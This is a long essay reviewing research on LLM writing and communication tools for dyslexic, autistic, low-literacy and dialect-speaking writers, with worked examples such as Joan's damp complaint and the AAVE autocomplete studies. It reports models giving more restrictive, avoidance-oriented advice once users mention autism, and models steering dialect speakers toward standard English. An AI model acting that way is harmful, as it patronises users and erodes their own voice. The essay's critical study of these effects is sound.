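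Limiting help might also protect people's sense that the work is theirs. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 college students to write an essay with no LLM, with up to three short answers from one, or with unlimited use. Essay quality did not differ measurably. In the limited group, 62.5% would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with 25% in the unlimited group, but with about eight students in each group, that is a difference of three people. The study also wasn't about dyslexic students, who might need more than three answers just to correct their spelling.

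In *Infrastructuring for Access*, Emily Wang and Aron Marie (2026) built a tool around Marie's existing habits. Marie is a dyslexic doctoral student in anthropology, and the spellcheckers he used failed on specialist terms, names and Vietnamese words. He sometimes had to compare the results of four searches to spell a single word. The tool is a personal dictionary that saves words from any web page, along with his notes, and suggests them as he types. He can find a word by how it begins, by letters in the middle or by something in his notes, which helps when he remembers the meaning but not the spelling.

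Over 31 weeks he added 167 words and inserted 112 into documents. More than half of the additions came from one session in which the pair imported names and titles from his reference list. Maintaining the dictionary still takes work, but he does it once per word instead of every time he needs the word. Because Marie chooses each entry, the tool is personal without reading all his messages. It can't fix the tone of an email. A study of one man, who is also an author of the paper, also can't show how many dyslexic writers would maintain a dictionary.

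### Autistic workers and a disguised human

Autistic people often prefer writing to talking. Haroon and Dogar (2024), in *TwIPS*, a paper on an AI texting app for autistic users, cite a study of 245 autistic adults who, on average, preferred email and text messages to meeting face to face. In *Investigating the Experience of Autistic Individuals in Software Engineering* (2025), interviewees said they can go back to a written message later. But they still have to guess what an unclear message means and how a blunt one will sound to someone else.

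Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, asked whether an LLM could help autistic adults with communication at work. Eleven participants brought their own questions to two chatbots, Paprika and Pepper, and had two conversations with each. Paprika ran on GPT-4. Pepper was a graduate student pretending to be a chatbot, so that participants could criticise the answers without worrying about hurting anyone's feelings.

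Nine of the eleven preferred Paprika. They rated its helpfulness at 5.75 out of 7 on average, against 4.2 for Pepper, and felt it understood them better. After six sessions, the researchers noticed that Paprika was faster and wordier, so they delayed its replies and kept them close to the length of Pepper's. The remaining participants still rated Paprika higher.

Participants liked the numbered steps, the privacy and the polite tone, which one called "awfully earnest". Some had nobody else to ask, and one no longer took such problems to her husband because his reactions had hurt her. These are good reasons to want the tool, but Jang and colleagues point out that many have little to do with whether the advice is right. Pepper often asked follow-up questions, which seven participants found off-putting, while Paprika guessed at the situation and answered at once.

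The researchers then spent two and a half hours going through the transcripts with a counsellor who trains autistic students for work. She thought much of the general advice was sound, especially a suggestion to keep written records of a conflict with a supervisor. She worried more about what would happen when people tried to follow the rest. Paprika's advice to one person was to be "approachable", which doesn't help someone who doesn't know what that involves. Its advice was usually written as if conversations would go well, so it did not prepare people for a manager who refuses a request. Its advice to a veterinary assistant, always to put the patient first, could push her to overwork.

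The study doesn't show who was right, because nobody checked what happened when the participants went back to work. It also compared GPT-4 with one student and had one counsellor judge the results. But the disagreement would remain even with a much better model, because the counsellor and the participants wanted different things from it. The counsellor's job is to help people keep their jobs, which requires some conformity. The participants wanted a chatbot that would explain the rules patiently and leave the decision to them. Jang and colleagues therefore ask whose idea of good advice developers should train a model on. Two participants were reluctant to use the chatbot in the conflicts they were facing because they wanted their own voices to come through.

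### Access or masking?

Masking means suppressing autistic traits to fit in, which takes constant self-monitoring. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that masking can seriously damage autistic people's mental health. A tool that softens a blunt email might spare an autistic writer that effort, but it might also hide their autistic traits for them.

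*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for both views. It analysed 3,984 social media posts about autism and ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025. One user said they wanted to tell a colleague that he had ignored three messages in a week while customers grew furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note saying that the user's part of the system was working and that the colleague needed to take the lead. Other people used ChatGPT to work out what a confusing message meant.

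On this view, the tool gives access as an interpreter does. The user still decided what to demand and from whom, and got help only with the exhausting part. Non-autistic people also rewrite angry emails before sending them, and few would call that losing their identity. Withholding the tool would not make the colleague more tolerant of bluntness, so the autistic worker would be worse off for the sake of other people's principles.

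The case against such tools is about the effects of using them over a long period. Another user in the same collection came to rely on ChatGPT until they couldn't send an email without it, and called the result "the ultimate masking". Each polite reply they received was further evidence that their own way of writing wasn't good enough, and their colleagues had no chance to get used to it. *NeuroBridge* (2025) objects that most AI communication tools for disabled people encourage them to adapt to the majority's norms. The tool it presents uses an LLM to teach non-autistic people how autistic people express themselves. The National Autistic Society's *What support can I get at work as an autistic person?* also lists adjustments that colleagues can make, such as giving clear instructions and avoiding sarcasm.

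Ma and colleagues show that both gains and losses occur, but not how often. They found 239 kinds of statement about benefits and 50 about risks, but these figures don't measure how many people reported either. People who post about ChatGPT also probably have stronger feelings about it than most users.

The two sides could agree that colleagues should adapt too, but they differ over what an autistic worker should do until then. When somebody asks for help with a single email, the case for access is stronger. The objection becomes stronger when a program softens everything without being asked, because then nobody has decided that this reader needs it. Designers could also ask autistic writers the question that the charity asked Leon about formal English. If a writer would drop the softening for a manager who didn't mind directness, the tool should make it easy to switch off for that manager.

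Some autistic people reject the tools for reasons that changing the settings can't address. Ma and colleagues quote users who gave up ChatGPT, or argued against it, because of its environmental impact or because they thought it plagiarised other people's work. One had stopped using it even though they accepted that it could make life easier for autistic people.

### Telling the program about a diagnosis

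Users can tell the model that they are autistic to try to stop it giving advice that assumes they are not, but only two of Jang's participants did so. Paprika then gave them less advice that would require masking, such as to make eye contact or smile, but did not stop giving it. In one of these conversations, it also suggested that the person tell their employer about their autism, which can be risky.

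Wohn and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure on a much larger scale, using 345,000 answers from six LLMs. They wrote dilemmas based on 12 stereotypes, such as whether a tired employee should join colleagues for drinks or go home. They first checked that the models' advice changed when the user claimed to have the stereotypical trait or its opposite. They then found that the models were more likely to recommend avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance when a user mentioned autism than when they didn't.

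A model could therefore advise an autistic worker to smile and join in if she didn't mention her diagnosis, but to stay at home if she did. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic people about these results. Some found the cautious advice supportive, while others thought it treated them like children and could discourage people who wanted friends. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the size of the effect may have changed. Researchers are also trying to prevent the opposite fault. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), which studies how models respond to information about users whose minds work differently from the majority's, draws on research into masking for an instruction called the "Non-Conformity Safeguard".

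Users would often be safer stating a preference instead of a diagnosis. A request such as "Give me exact steps and tell me what to do if she says no" would have dealt with two of the counsellor's complaints without giving the model a stereotype to work from. A preference also reveals less about the user if somebody else sees the conversation.

### One default for two writers

Dyslexic and autistic writers both want readers to understand them as they intended. Six of LaMPost's participants recalled recipients misreading their tone, including one whose readers thought he was angry when he was only explaining himself. An autistic person who worries about sounding aggressive has much the same problem. People in both groups also valued privacy and a clear layout, and wanted to make the final decision about what they sent.

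Those shared values can still require different designs. Suppose Nadia, who is dyslexic, and Owen, who is autistic and reads quickly, each email a supplier: "You sent the wrong part again. Please send the right one by Friday." Nadia has misspelled two words. Their email program automatically polishes each message and shows only the result. Nadia has just one short text to check, and she can have it read aloud. Owen finds that the program has added "I hope you're well" and replaced the Friday deadline he meant with "when you get a chance".

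If the program instead lists every proposed change with a reason, Owen can learn that "again" might sound like an accusation and decide to keep it, but Nadia has to read several explanations of tone before reaching her two spelling mistakes. A better default for both would correct the spelling, mark the corrections, and leave the tone alone until the writer asks about it.

Even this would not suit everyone. Two of LaMPost's participants wanted an explanation button, and three of Jang's sometimes found Paprika's long answers overwhelming. Some people are both dyslexic and autistic, and may want both Owen's control over tone and Nadia's short lists. The program should therefore let people set tone control and list length separately, rather than offer a "dyslexia mode" and an "autism mode".

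## What does a writing tool need to do for someone who reads and writes little?

A writing tool needs to let people check a letter they can't read. Nadia, the dyslexic writer, could find a wrong word with some effort, and Owen could see at a glance that his deadline had gone. Joan, the tenant who talks fluently but cannot read, could do neither. An LLM can turn a minute of her talk into a competent letter, but she has to send it in her own name without knowing what it says.

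### Where errors get through

Suppose Joan opens the charity's complaint tool and says, "There's damp in the back bedroom. I told them on the thirtieth of March and nobody came. My grandson's chest is bad." A speech recogniser transcribes this, an LLM drafts a letter, a computer voice reads it to her, and she tells the tool to send it. She can miss an error at any of these steps.

| Step | What could go wrong | Would Joan notice? |
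|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | "Thirtieth" becomes "thirteenth" | Not unless she hears the date again |
| Drafting | The letter says she has complained "repeatedly", or leaves out her grandson | Only if she hears the whole letter |
| Reading back | The voice reads a page of formal English faster than she can follow | She may not know that she missed anything |
| Sending | The letter goes to her previous landlord | No, because the letter itself is fine |
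| Getting a reply | The landlord writes to offer a visit on Tuesday | Only if someone reads it to her in time |

People who cannot read have always had to trust whoever wrote for them. A neighbour who wasn't sure of a date would probably ask, but software may write down the more likely date without checking.

In *FormBharo* (2026), Dalmia, Midha and Doshi measured how often such errors reach the finished document. FormBharo is a phone service that enrols mothers in rural India in a health programme, and a charity there is piloting it. One LLM picks the answers out of the transcribed speech, rule-based software checks them and chooses the next question, and another LLM phrases that question. The team assembled 960 simulated calls from scripted answers recorded by five Hindi speakers. Given perfect transcripts, the model they chose for picking out answers got every field of the form right.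 When it was given transcripts from the speech recogniser they chose, 7.5% of the fields were wrong or missing.

The rules require a phone number to have ten digits and a birth date to be in the past, so they catch some mistakes but not a wrong digit or a plausible wrong date. The test also marked a spoken reply as faulty if it repeated the caller's answer. Leaving out the repetition keeps calls short, but it removes the caller's best chance of hearing that the system has recorded something else. Dalmia and colleagues accept that wider use would require ways to confirm or correct answers. Real callers also hesitate and change their minds, unlike the scripted ones.

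### What two decades of interface research found

In 2014, Medhi Thies reviewed research, much of it from India, on designing technology for people like Joan. People with little literacy avoided complex functions and used their phones mainly for talking. Many found even the contact list too difficult, so they dialled the full number for every call. First-time users could not use text-based interfaces at all. When something went wrong, people often blamed themselves instead of the technology, so Joan might well assume that a wrong date in her letter was her own mistake.

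Speaking to the system was only a partial solution. In one comparison, more people finished their tasks with pictures and recorded speech than by talking to the system, although those who understood the talking system were faster. In a study of farming videos, people could speak or touch the screen, and they used touch for more than half of their attempts. One woman was too shy to speak because her in-laws were listening outside the room. Joan may also not want to dictate a complaint where the neighbours can hear it.

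Srivastava, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable UI Design Guidelines for Smartphone Applications Inclusive of Low-Literate Users*, condensed 53 papers published between 2000 and 2019 into 13 guidelines, known as SARAL. The guidelines include combining text with sound and pictures, using numbers, avoiding jargon and deep menus, and building human helpers into the design. They are sensible, but the review left out speech interfaces and studies of disabled people. The 20 people who evaluated the guidelines were designers, researchers and design students. None of the guidelines covers how to check text that the app has written.

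According to the review, people who can read a little need different designs from people who can't read at all. In a study it cites, people with some reading ability relied less and less on the audio as they got used to an interface with both text and audio. Removing all the text to help Joan would therefore make the tool worse for many other low-literacy users.

### How LLM speech tools differ from dictation

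Ordinary dictation writes down a person's words in the order they say them. The speaker still has to plan the letter, then read it to correct it. LLM tools take over much of this work in different ways.

Rambler works on what the speaker has already said. It stores each recording as a separate block of text, removes the hesitations and completes broken sentences. The writer can then view each block as a shorter or longer summary, split it by topic, merge it with another, or ask for a change such as a friendlier tone. The researchers call this editing at the level of the gist, because the writer moves ideas around instead of correcting words. In *Rambler in the Wild* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues had 12 academic and creative writers use the tool for up to ten days. One of them dictated a five-point outline for a letter and had the LLM expand each point from one sentence to about five. That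 writer could read and judge the result, but Joan would have a letter in which she had said only about one sentence in five.

StepWrite starts earlier, by asking spoken questions. For Joan's letter, it might first ask where the damp is, then when she reported it. After each answer, an LLM reads the whole conversation and decides whether to ask another question. When there are no more questions, the program chooses a tone and writes a draft, with instructions to use only what the person has told it. A checking module compares the draft with the answers, lists anything missing, inconsistent or unsupported, and has the faulty passages rewritten, up to ten times by default.

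El Alaoui, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared the writing tool StepWrite with Microsoft Word's dictation and ChatGPT's voice mode. While walking or keeping their hands busy, 25 people used each tool to write an invitation and a reply to a professor. They made an average of 1.5 edits to the invitations written with StepWrite, 2.7 to those written with ChatGPT and 7.6 to the dictated ones, though the difference between StepWrite and ChatGPT could have been due to chance. StepWrite was the slowest, taking about four minutes per invitation compared with two and a half for ChatGPT.

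Neither Rambler nor StepWrite was tested with low-literacy users. Rambler's writers had proved they were proficient in English, and 92% of StepWrite's participants had been to college. StepWrite's participants also finished every draft by reading it on a screen and correcting it with a keyboard, which Joan can't do.

StepWrite's questions still look like the better starting point for her, because they don't require her to plan a letter or look at a screen. Its checking module would also probably catch the word "repeatedly", since she never said it. But the module compares the draft with the transcript, not the recording, so a date wrongly transcribed as 13 March would pass if the letter repeated it. Correcting mistakes could also be tedious, because changing an early answer deletes all the later ones.

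### How to check without reading

Blind people have a similar problem with software that describes pictures. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) surveyed 1,070 disabled Americans who use AI and 665 AI users without disabilities. It says AI can be especially useful for turning one form of information into another, such as pictures into text or text into speech, but lists limited accuracy among the risks. In 2025, a panel of 32 experts assembled by the foundation predicted that picture descriptions could contain mistakes users would not notice. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports research showing that AI systems often answer blind users without signalling any uncertainty.

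Joan's letter is easier to check than a description of a photograph. To check a description, a blind person needs a sighted helper or a second description, which may contain the same mistake. A computer voice can read Joan's letter aloud without interpreting it. She loses this advantage if the tool summarises the letter instead. If it says "I've told them about the damp", Joan has to rely on a description, as the blind person does.

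Most existing aids for understanding AI output are built for people who can see and read. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) note in *Misfitting With AI* that earlier research mostly studied how sighted people understand AI output, and produced explanations that depend on vision. Writing tools similarly mark their changes with underlining and crossed-out words, which help only people who can read.

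Reading the letter aloud isn't enough, because Joan can't glance back at a sentence she half heard. She may also approve the letter just to be agreeable. In the "Yours is Better!" experiment that Medhi Thies cites, people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's device to an identical one, and five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner with a translator. A charity worker who holds out the phone and asks "Is that all right?" would probably have the same effect, though a computer voice may not.

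A better check would make Joan supply the fact again. After drafting the letter, the tool could ask "What day did you tell them?" and compare her answer with the date in the letter. If the two differ, or if the recogniser was unsure the first time, the tool could ask whether she meant the end of March or the middle. It could also show "30" in large figures, since many people who can't read words can read short numbers. But showing the number won't work for everyone, since eight in ten adults with low literacy in the Netherlands also have low numeracy, according to Guo, Hu and Baets in *Enhancing Accessibility and User Experience through Voice-and-Text Multimodal AI*.

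Guo and colleagues are developing Mijke, a WhatsApp chatbot that directs people in Eindhoven to public services and answers in both speech and text. Their pilot had one participant, a Dutch speaker who used to have low literacy. The participant asked about taxes and wanted the chatbot to repeat the question, because "that would show she understood my question". The participant understood the answer faster when reading along while listening, and found speaking more nerve-racking than typing. WhatsApp's blue tick made the chatbot seem trustworthy to the participant, although it doesn't show that the tax advice is correct. A pilot with one person who no longer has low literacy provides very little evidence about people who do, so the planned tests with current low-literacy users will matter more.

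A human helper could catch most of the remaining errors by comparing the letter with Joan's recording. But the helper would learn about her grandson's chest, and Joan would have to wait until somebody was free. She might accept that for a letter about eviction but not for one about a dripping tap, so the tool should let her choose whether to use a helper for each letter.

### Who already uses these tools?

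Field evidence from poorer countries is recent and scarce. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that earlier research had not documented what people there use AI assistants for in their own languages.

Some people use LLMs without the internet. The phone company Africell sells AfriGPT, a chatbot that works by text message, in Sierra Leone and other African countries. It costs $0.44 for a month of unlimited messages or $0.03 for a day, according to Levine's *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything*. Some customers buy a single day every few months and use it heavily. Levine and a colleague are studying the service in Sierra Leone, where fewer than half of adults own a phone of any kind. They expect its users to be poorer and more rural than ChatGPT's, and to ask more about farming and schoolwork,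 but these are still hypotheses.

AfriGPT solves the problem of internet access but still requires people to read. Messages in either direction are limited to 160 characters. Joan's three sentences would fit, if someone typed them for her, but the finished letter would not. Because the chatbot remembers nothing from one message to the next, it also couldn't build up a letter through questions as StepWrite does.

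Spoken systems reach people who can't read. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) describes one designed with VSD, for which local health workers chose the voice and the forms of address. Maurya put ten questions to 315 women in rural India, none of whom had a degree and 38% of whom had never been to school. The women answered an average of 46% of the questions on paper, with a volunteer reading them aloud, and 74% in a plain automated phone call. They answered 83% when the call used a slower, more respectful voice and reminded them that they could skip questions. Adding everyday forms of address, local dialect and small noises of encouragement raised this to 89%, but this last gain could have been due to chance.

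Difficulty with reading can't explain the whole difference, because a volunteer read the paper questions aloud. Several questions were about periods and contraception, and some women may have found a phone call less embarrassing than answering someone local. If so, they valued privacy at least as much as ease of use. The study doesn't show whether this is true, because Maurya did not assign the formats at random or check whether the answers were true.

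It is also an odd example of value-sensitive design. The health workers spoke for the women, who did not choose the voice themselves. Neither group knew that the voice belonged to an AI. Maurya worried that explaining this properly might require extra training, and acknowledges that withholding it limited the women's consent and autonomy. Disclosure was one of the criteria for informed consent that Friedman's team drew up for browser cookies. Joan would need to know what she is talking to before she could decide how carefully to check its work.

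Some evidence suggests that AI writing in the United States has spread beyond well-educated areas. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 complaints to the country's consumer finance regulator. They used word patterns to estimate how much of the text an LLM had written or substantially changed. In late 2024, the estimated share was 19.9% in areas where fewer people had degrees than is typical for the state and 17.4% elsewhere, the reverse of the usual pattern for new technology.

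The gap is small, and it is between areas rather than individuals, so the complaints in a less-educated area could come mostly from its graduates. Even if they don't, an adult without a degree can usually read well enough to check a letter. The share was also much lower in rural areas than in cities, at 10.9% against 18.2%. Liang and colleagues suggest that LLMs may be helping people whom companies usually ignore, but leave open whether the complaints got better results.

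### Does better writing get better results?

The best evidence on this question comes from petitions. In 2023, the website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before people in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this delay as a natural experiment. The researchers measured how petitions changed in the first three countries and subtracted the change in Australia, so that anything affecting all four countries would cancel out.

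With access to the tool, the typical petition became about 50% longer, and human raters judged these petitions better written and more persuasive. The petitions were also more alike, and they were no more likely to reach ten signatures. The share that received a comment within a month fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. People whose first petition had failed seemed to have the most to gain, but they did no better with the tool than without it.

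Corpus and colleagues suggest several explanations. The petitions may have been better written but no more specific, readers may have suspected AI, or people may have done less to promote a petition that didn't feel like theirs. The study can't establish which is right. Specific detail would matter most to Joan, because a housing officer needs to know which room is damp and when she reported it, and an elegant paragraph on the importance of safe housing wouldn't include that information.

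These results don't show that the tool would fail Joan. Corpus and colleagues did not select writers for low literacy, and everyone they studied had managed to publish a petition. They compared plain petitions with polished ones, whereas Joan's alternative may be no letter at all. A petition also needs strangers to volunteer their support, while a landlord may have a duty to answer. But the number of people writing petitions did not rise, so there is no sign that the tool enabled many people to write one who couldn't before. The tool still required its users to type a description into a website.

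The typical petition went from an American eighth-grade reading level to between ninth and tenth grade. This is a direct argument against polish, because harder text is harder for a low-literacy user to check, even when a computer reads it aloud. The charity should therefore aim for a short letter in words Joan would use herself, unless she has a reason to want something grander.

### Writing for people or teaching them to write

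A tool that writes Joan's letters doesn't teach her to read, so she will need it again for the landlord's reply and for the form from her grandson's school. If the charity runs out of money, or she can't afford the phone bill, she loses that help. Supporters of teaching can add that learning to read would let her check everything, including what the tool writes, which having text read aloud to her does not.

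But learning to read well enough to judge a formal letter could take an adult years, and Joan needs to report the damp this week. Nobody tells people who can read to study law before they hire a solicitor. It would be insulting to make Joan sit through a spelling lesson before she can report a health hazard, and many people in her position would give up on the complaint.

A tool can write the letter now and still give the person a chance to learn, so the two aims conflict less than they seem to. It could highlight each word as the voice reads it, which would take no extra time. The participant in the Mijke pilot liked reading along, and the people in the study that Srivastava and colleagues cite needed the audio less over time. The German pupils who revised their own drafts with ChatGPT's comments wrote better, but they could already write a draft and also had lessons. The studies of Rambler,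 StepWrite, FormBharo and Mijke did not measure whether anybody's reading or writing improved, so it is still a guess that adults would learn from such a tool.

What Joan wants to learn also matters. She might never care to write to a landlord but still want to write her grandson's birthday card without help. A designer who asked her only about complaint letters would not find that out.

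## What happens when the tool does not share the writer's dialect or culture?

A writing tool built around standard American English often marks correct writing in other dialects as wrong, and its suggestions can make texts from different countries more alike. Unlike Joan, who could not read the letter she was sending, a graduate who speaks AAVE or Indian English can read every word, but she may have to decide many times a day whether to keep her own phrasing or accept the program's.

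### Names, slang and the red line

In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools and watched them use two. Each participant spent three minutes in Google Docs writing to an imaginary best friend about a piece of gossip. The researchers invited slang but did not mention AAVE, because they wanted people to write as they normally would. Participants then talked through what Google Docs had underlined, pasted the message into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the story for ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

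Several participants were upset by the red line that word processors put under names. One man said that his middle name always came up as a spelling mistake. A woman hated seeing the line under her own name and other Black people's names, and said it made her self-conscious about words she knew were right. Everyday expressions were a problem too. Another participant expected that if she typed "fleek", as in "on fleek" (perfect), the program would suggest "flake". She concluded that the software "wasn't built for us". Autocorrect could be worse than underlining because it changed texts to friends before they were sent. One woman had tried and failed to train her phone to accept her words.

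These complaints cover two technical problems. A program can accept "fleek" or a surname once the word is added to its dictionary. But every word in Leon's "heat be off nights" is already in the dictionary, so the program has to recognise the grammar to leave that sentence alone.

Many participants also valued the tools, mostly for work. One said they helped Black people communicate confidently with people around the world. Another thought that help with an email might get a job applicant past automated screening. A third said that people use Grammarly to sound more intelligent and then sound "like an American person, or like a Caucasian person". She thought some people equate sounding intelligent with sounding American or white, though she did not.

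So the same person may want an employer to take her seriously and also want software to stop treating her English as inferior. Software could offer separate settings to handle this value tension. One participant suggested a mode for writers and another for academic work, then changed her mind because calling standard English the academic mode would still exclude people. Naming the settings after readers, such as a friend or a manager, would avoid that label, but the manager's setting would probably still produce standard English, for the same reason that Leon's landlord gets formal letters.

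Basoah and colleagues, who don't call their study value-sensitive design, found that a tool's correction can hurt people even when they are sure they are right. One student said, "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". The team recruited partly through the lead researcher's social media accounts and group chats. Twelve of the 13 participants were under 35 and ten had at least a bachelor's degree, so the study provides little evidence about older people or those who find standard English hard to write.

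### Should a tool write in AAVE?

Participants had mixed reactions to ChatGPT's attempts to continue their gossip. In one published example, a participant described somebody's family as "a lil sus", and ChatGPT continued with "Suspicion central, for real" and offered to "give you the 411". One woman gave its attempt at her story an "A for effort". Another said its continuation of hers seemed to draw on 1970s films with Black characters, and she found it almost disrespectful for a program to continue what she was saying.

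That second woman still wanted AI to understand AAVE, and thought it should perhaps reply in AAVE at times if it could avoid stereotypes. Two men thought a tool that could write AAVE would be more inclusive. The participants therefore disagreed much more about whether a program should write their dialect than about whether it should understand it. A tool could understand the dialect without writing it. For example, it could read "heat be off nights" correctly, leave it unchanged and write its own messages in standard English.

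Some participants objected to more than the inaccuracy of the imitation, which better models could reduce. They felt that AAVE belonged in Black communities and that wider use would dilute it, so a flawless imitation would not satisfy them and might bother them more. Leon may see it differently, because a device that writes only standard English can't finish his sentences the way he would. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Black users wanted to choose when a model used the dialect. That choice would suit both Leon and the woman who felt insulted, as long as the program used the dialect only when asked.

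Other varieties of English have the same problem. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026) is a written discussion among sociolinguists. Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result began "People wey dey do research for different areas", and she judged that nobody would still consider it academic. Christian Mair explained that such requests tend to produce text full of Nigerian Pidgin, a separate variety, instead of the standard English that educated Nigerians write. He also found that models couldn't keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs.

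These are single experiments by individual scholars, and newer models may well have fixed the spelling. But they describe a tool that Americanises a Nigerian academic's English by default and caricatures her variety of English when she names it.

### Measuring prejudice against a dialect

Even if a writing tool leaves a person's dialect alone, that dialect may affect how another program assesses them. Leon's housing office, for example, could use an LLM to decide which complaints look credible.

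Linguists have long tested people for this kind of prejudice with the matched-guise method, in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and describe the speaker. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans comparatively favourably when the text mentioned their race, but negatively when only the dialect indicated it. The gap was especially large in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A likely reason is that this training teaches a model to avoid insulting a group by name, and "heat be off nights" does not name a group.

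In the same year, Eve Fleisig and colleagues studied how ChatGPT responds to different varieties of English. According to Ugwuanyi and colleagues, Fleisig's team found that ChatGPT's replies reverted to American English almost immediately, in some cases by a margin of more than 60%.

Researchers have since repeated such tests with other tasks and dialects:

- Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language*, looked at social judgements related to housing. They compared standard American English with AAVE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found bias related both to race and to the prestige of the variety.
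- Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, measured how strongly models linked tweets to racial stereotypes. The bias was larger when a model saw the AAVE and standard versions together, and naming the dialects made it worse.

The effect of naming the dialects seems to conflict with the 2024 result, where mentioning race made the models more favourable. The two tests used different labels, and a model may have learned to avoid negative judgements when it sees "Black" but not when it sees the name of a dialect. A designer shouldn't assume that telling a model which dialect to expect will make it fairer. Kondapally and colleagues also tried retraining a model to treat the two versions alike. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but was less reliable for comparisons.

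*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* comes closest to testing an autocomplete. Its researchers started from 17,495 tweets by probable AAVE speakers and had an LLM translate them into standard English, which worked for all but 16. They then gave six models the opening of a tweet, *x*, and two endings with the same meaning, and calculated

*b* = log *P*(AAVE ending | *x*) − log *P*(standard ending | *x*)

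where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to an ending. If the opening is in AAVE and *b* is negative, the model expects the writer to switch to standard English halfway through. All six models leaned that way overall. When the researchers asked the models to choose an ending for "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six picked "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The bias was strongest in sentences with features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody".

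Autocomplete normally suggests words to which its model assigns a high probability, so a tool built on these models would keep steering an AAVE speaker towards standard English. The evidence has some limits. Three AAVE speakers checked a sample of 2,000 translations, but the rest were only checked automatically. The tweets come from a collection published in 2016, and the six models, released in 2024 and 2025, are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

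The probable causes lie in how models are trained and will be harder to remove. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that AAVE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because quality filters remove it. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often give AAVE lower scores. Adding more AAVE to the data would help less if a later stage of training penalised the model for using it.

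### The same autocomplete in India and the United States

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how autocomplete affects writers from another culture. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, each of whom had lived in only one country. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The suggestions were up to ten words long, and people pressed Tab to accept them.

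The model already gave American suggestions, so the researchers did not instruct it to. The first food it offered Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity it suggested.

Indians nevertheless relied on the suggestions more. On average, 53% of the text in their finished pieces came from the program, compared with 42% for Americans.

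| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, Indian writers | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, American writers | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a classifier identified the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

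Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more from the tool than Indians did, and that it made Indians write more like Americans. The first conclusion is doubtful, and the second is partly right.

### Did Americans gain more?

The times in the table don't favour Americans. Indian writers saved 35% and Americans 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An American advantage appeared only when the researchers divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they had accepted, and then only in texts with up to seven accepted suggestions. This is a poor measure of how much a suggestion helps, because the speed includes the words people typed themselves. Suppose two people each accept three suggestions, and each suggestion saves ten seconds. The faster typist will get the higher score, although the tool helped both equally. Americans without suggestions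 finished sooner than Indians without them, so the measure probably favoured Americans.

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that the suggestions suited Indians less well, because Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their texts and Americans in 59.4%. They report this gap as highly significant, but their test drew 100 random samples from each group's texts and treated them as 100 separate measurements. Drawing more samples would have made the gap look more significant without adding any data. The actual data are 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, so a simple comparison has a standard error of about six percentage points, and chance could easily produce a gap of four.

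The researchers call the unequal benefit a quality-of-service harm. Their experiment doesn't establish this harm, but it is plausible, since it takes effort to keep ignoring suggestions of pizza when you want to write about biryani.

### Did Indians write more like Americans?

The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model produces to represent the text. They then compared pairs of texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which has a maximum of 1 and is usually higher the more the texts have in common. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them.

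This rise is also less certain than the test suggests. The test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, but only 118 people wrote the texts, and each text appears in dozens of pairs. One unusual text would affect every pair that includes it.

Similarity alone also doesn't show which group moved towards the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared texts written with suggestions in each country with unaided texts from the other. Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans moved towards the Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the researchers did not test whether one was reliably larger. Indians also took more of their text from the program, so they would probably have moved further whatever style it suggested.

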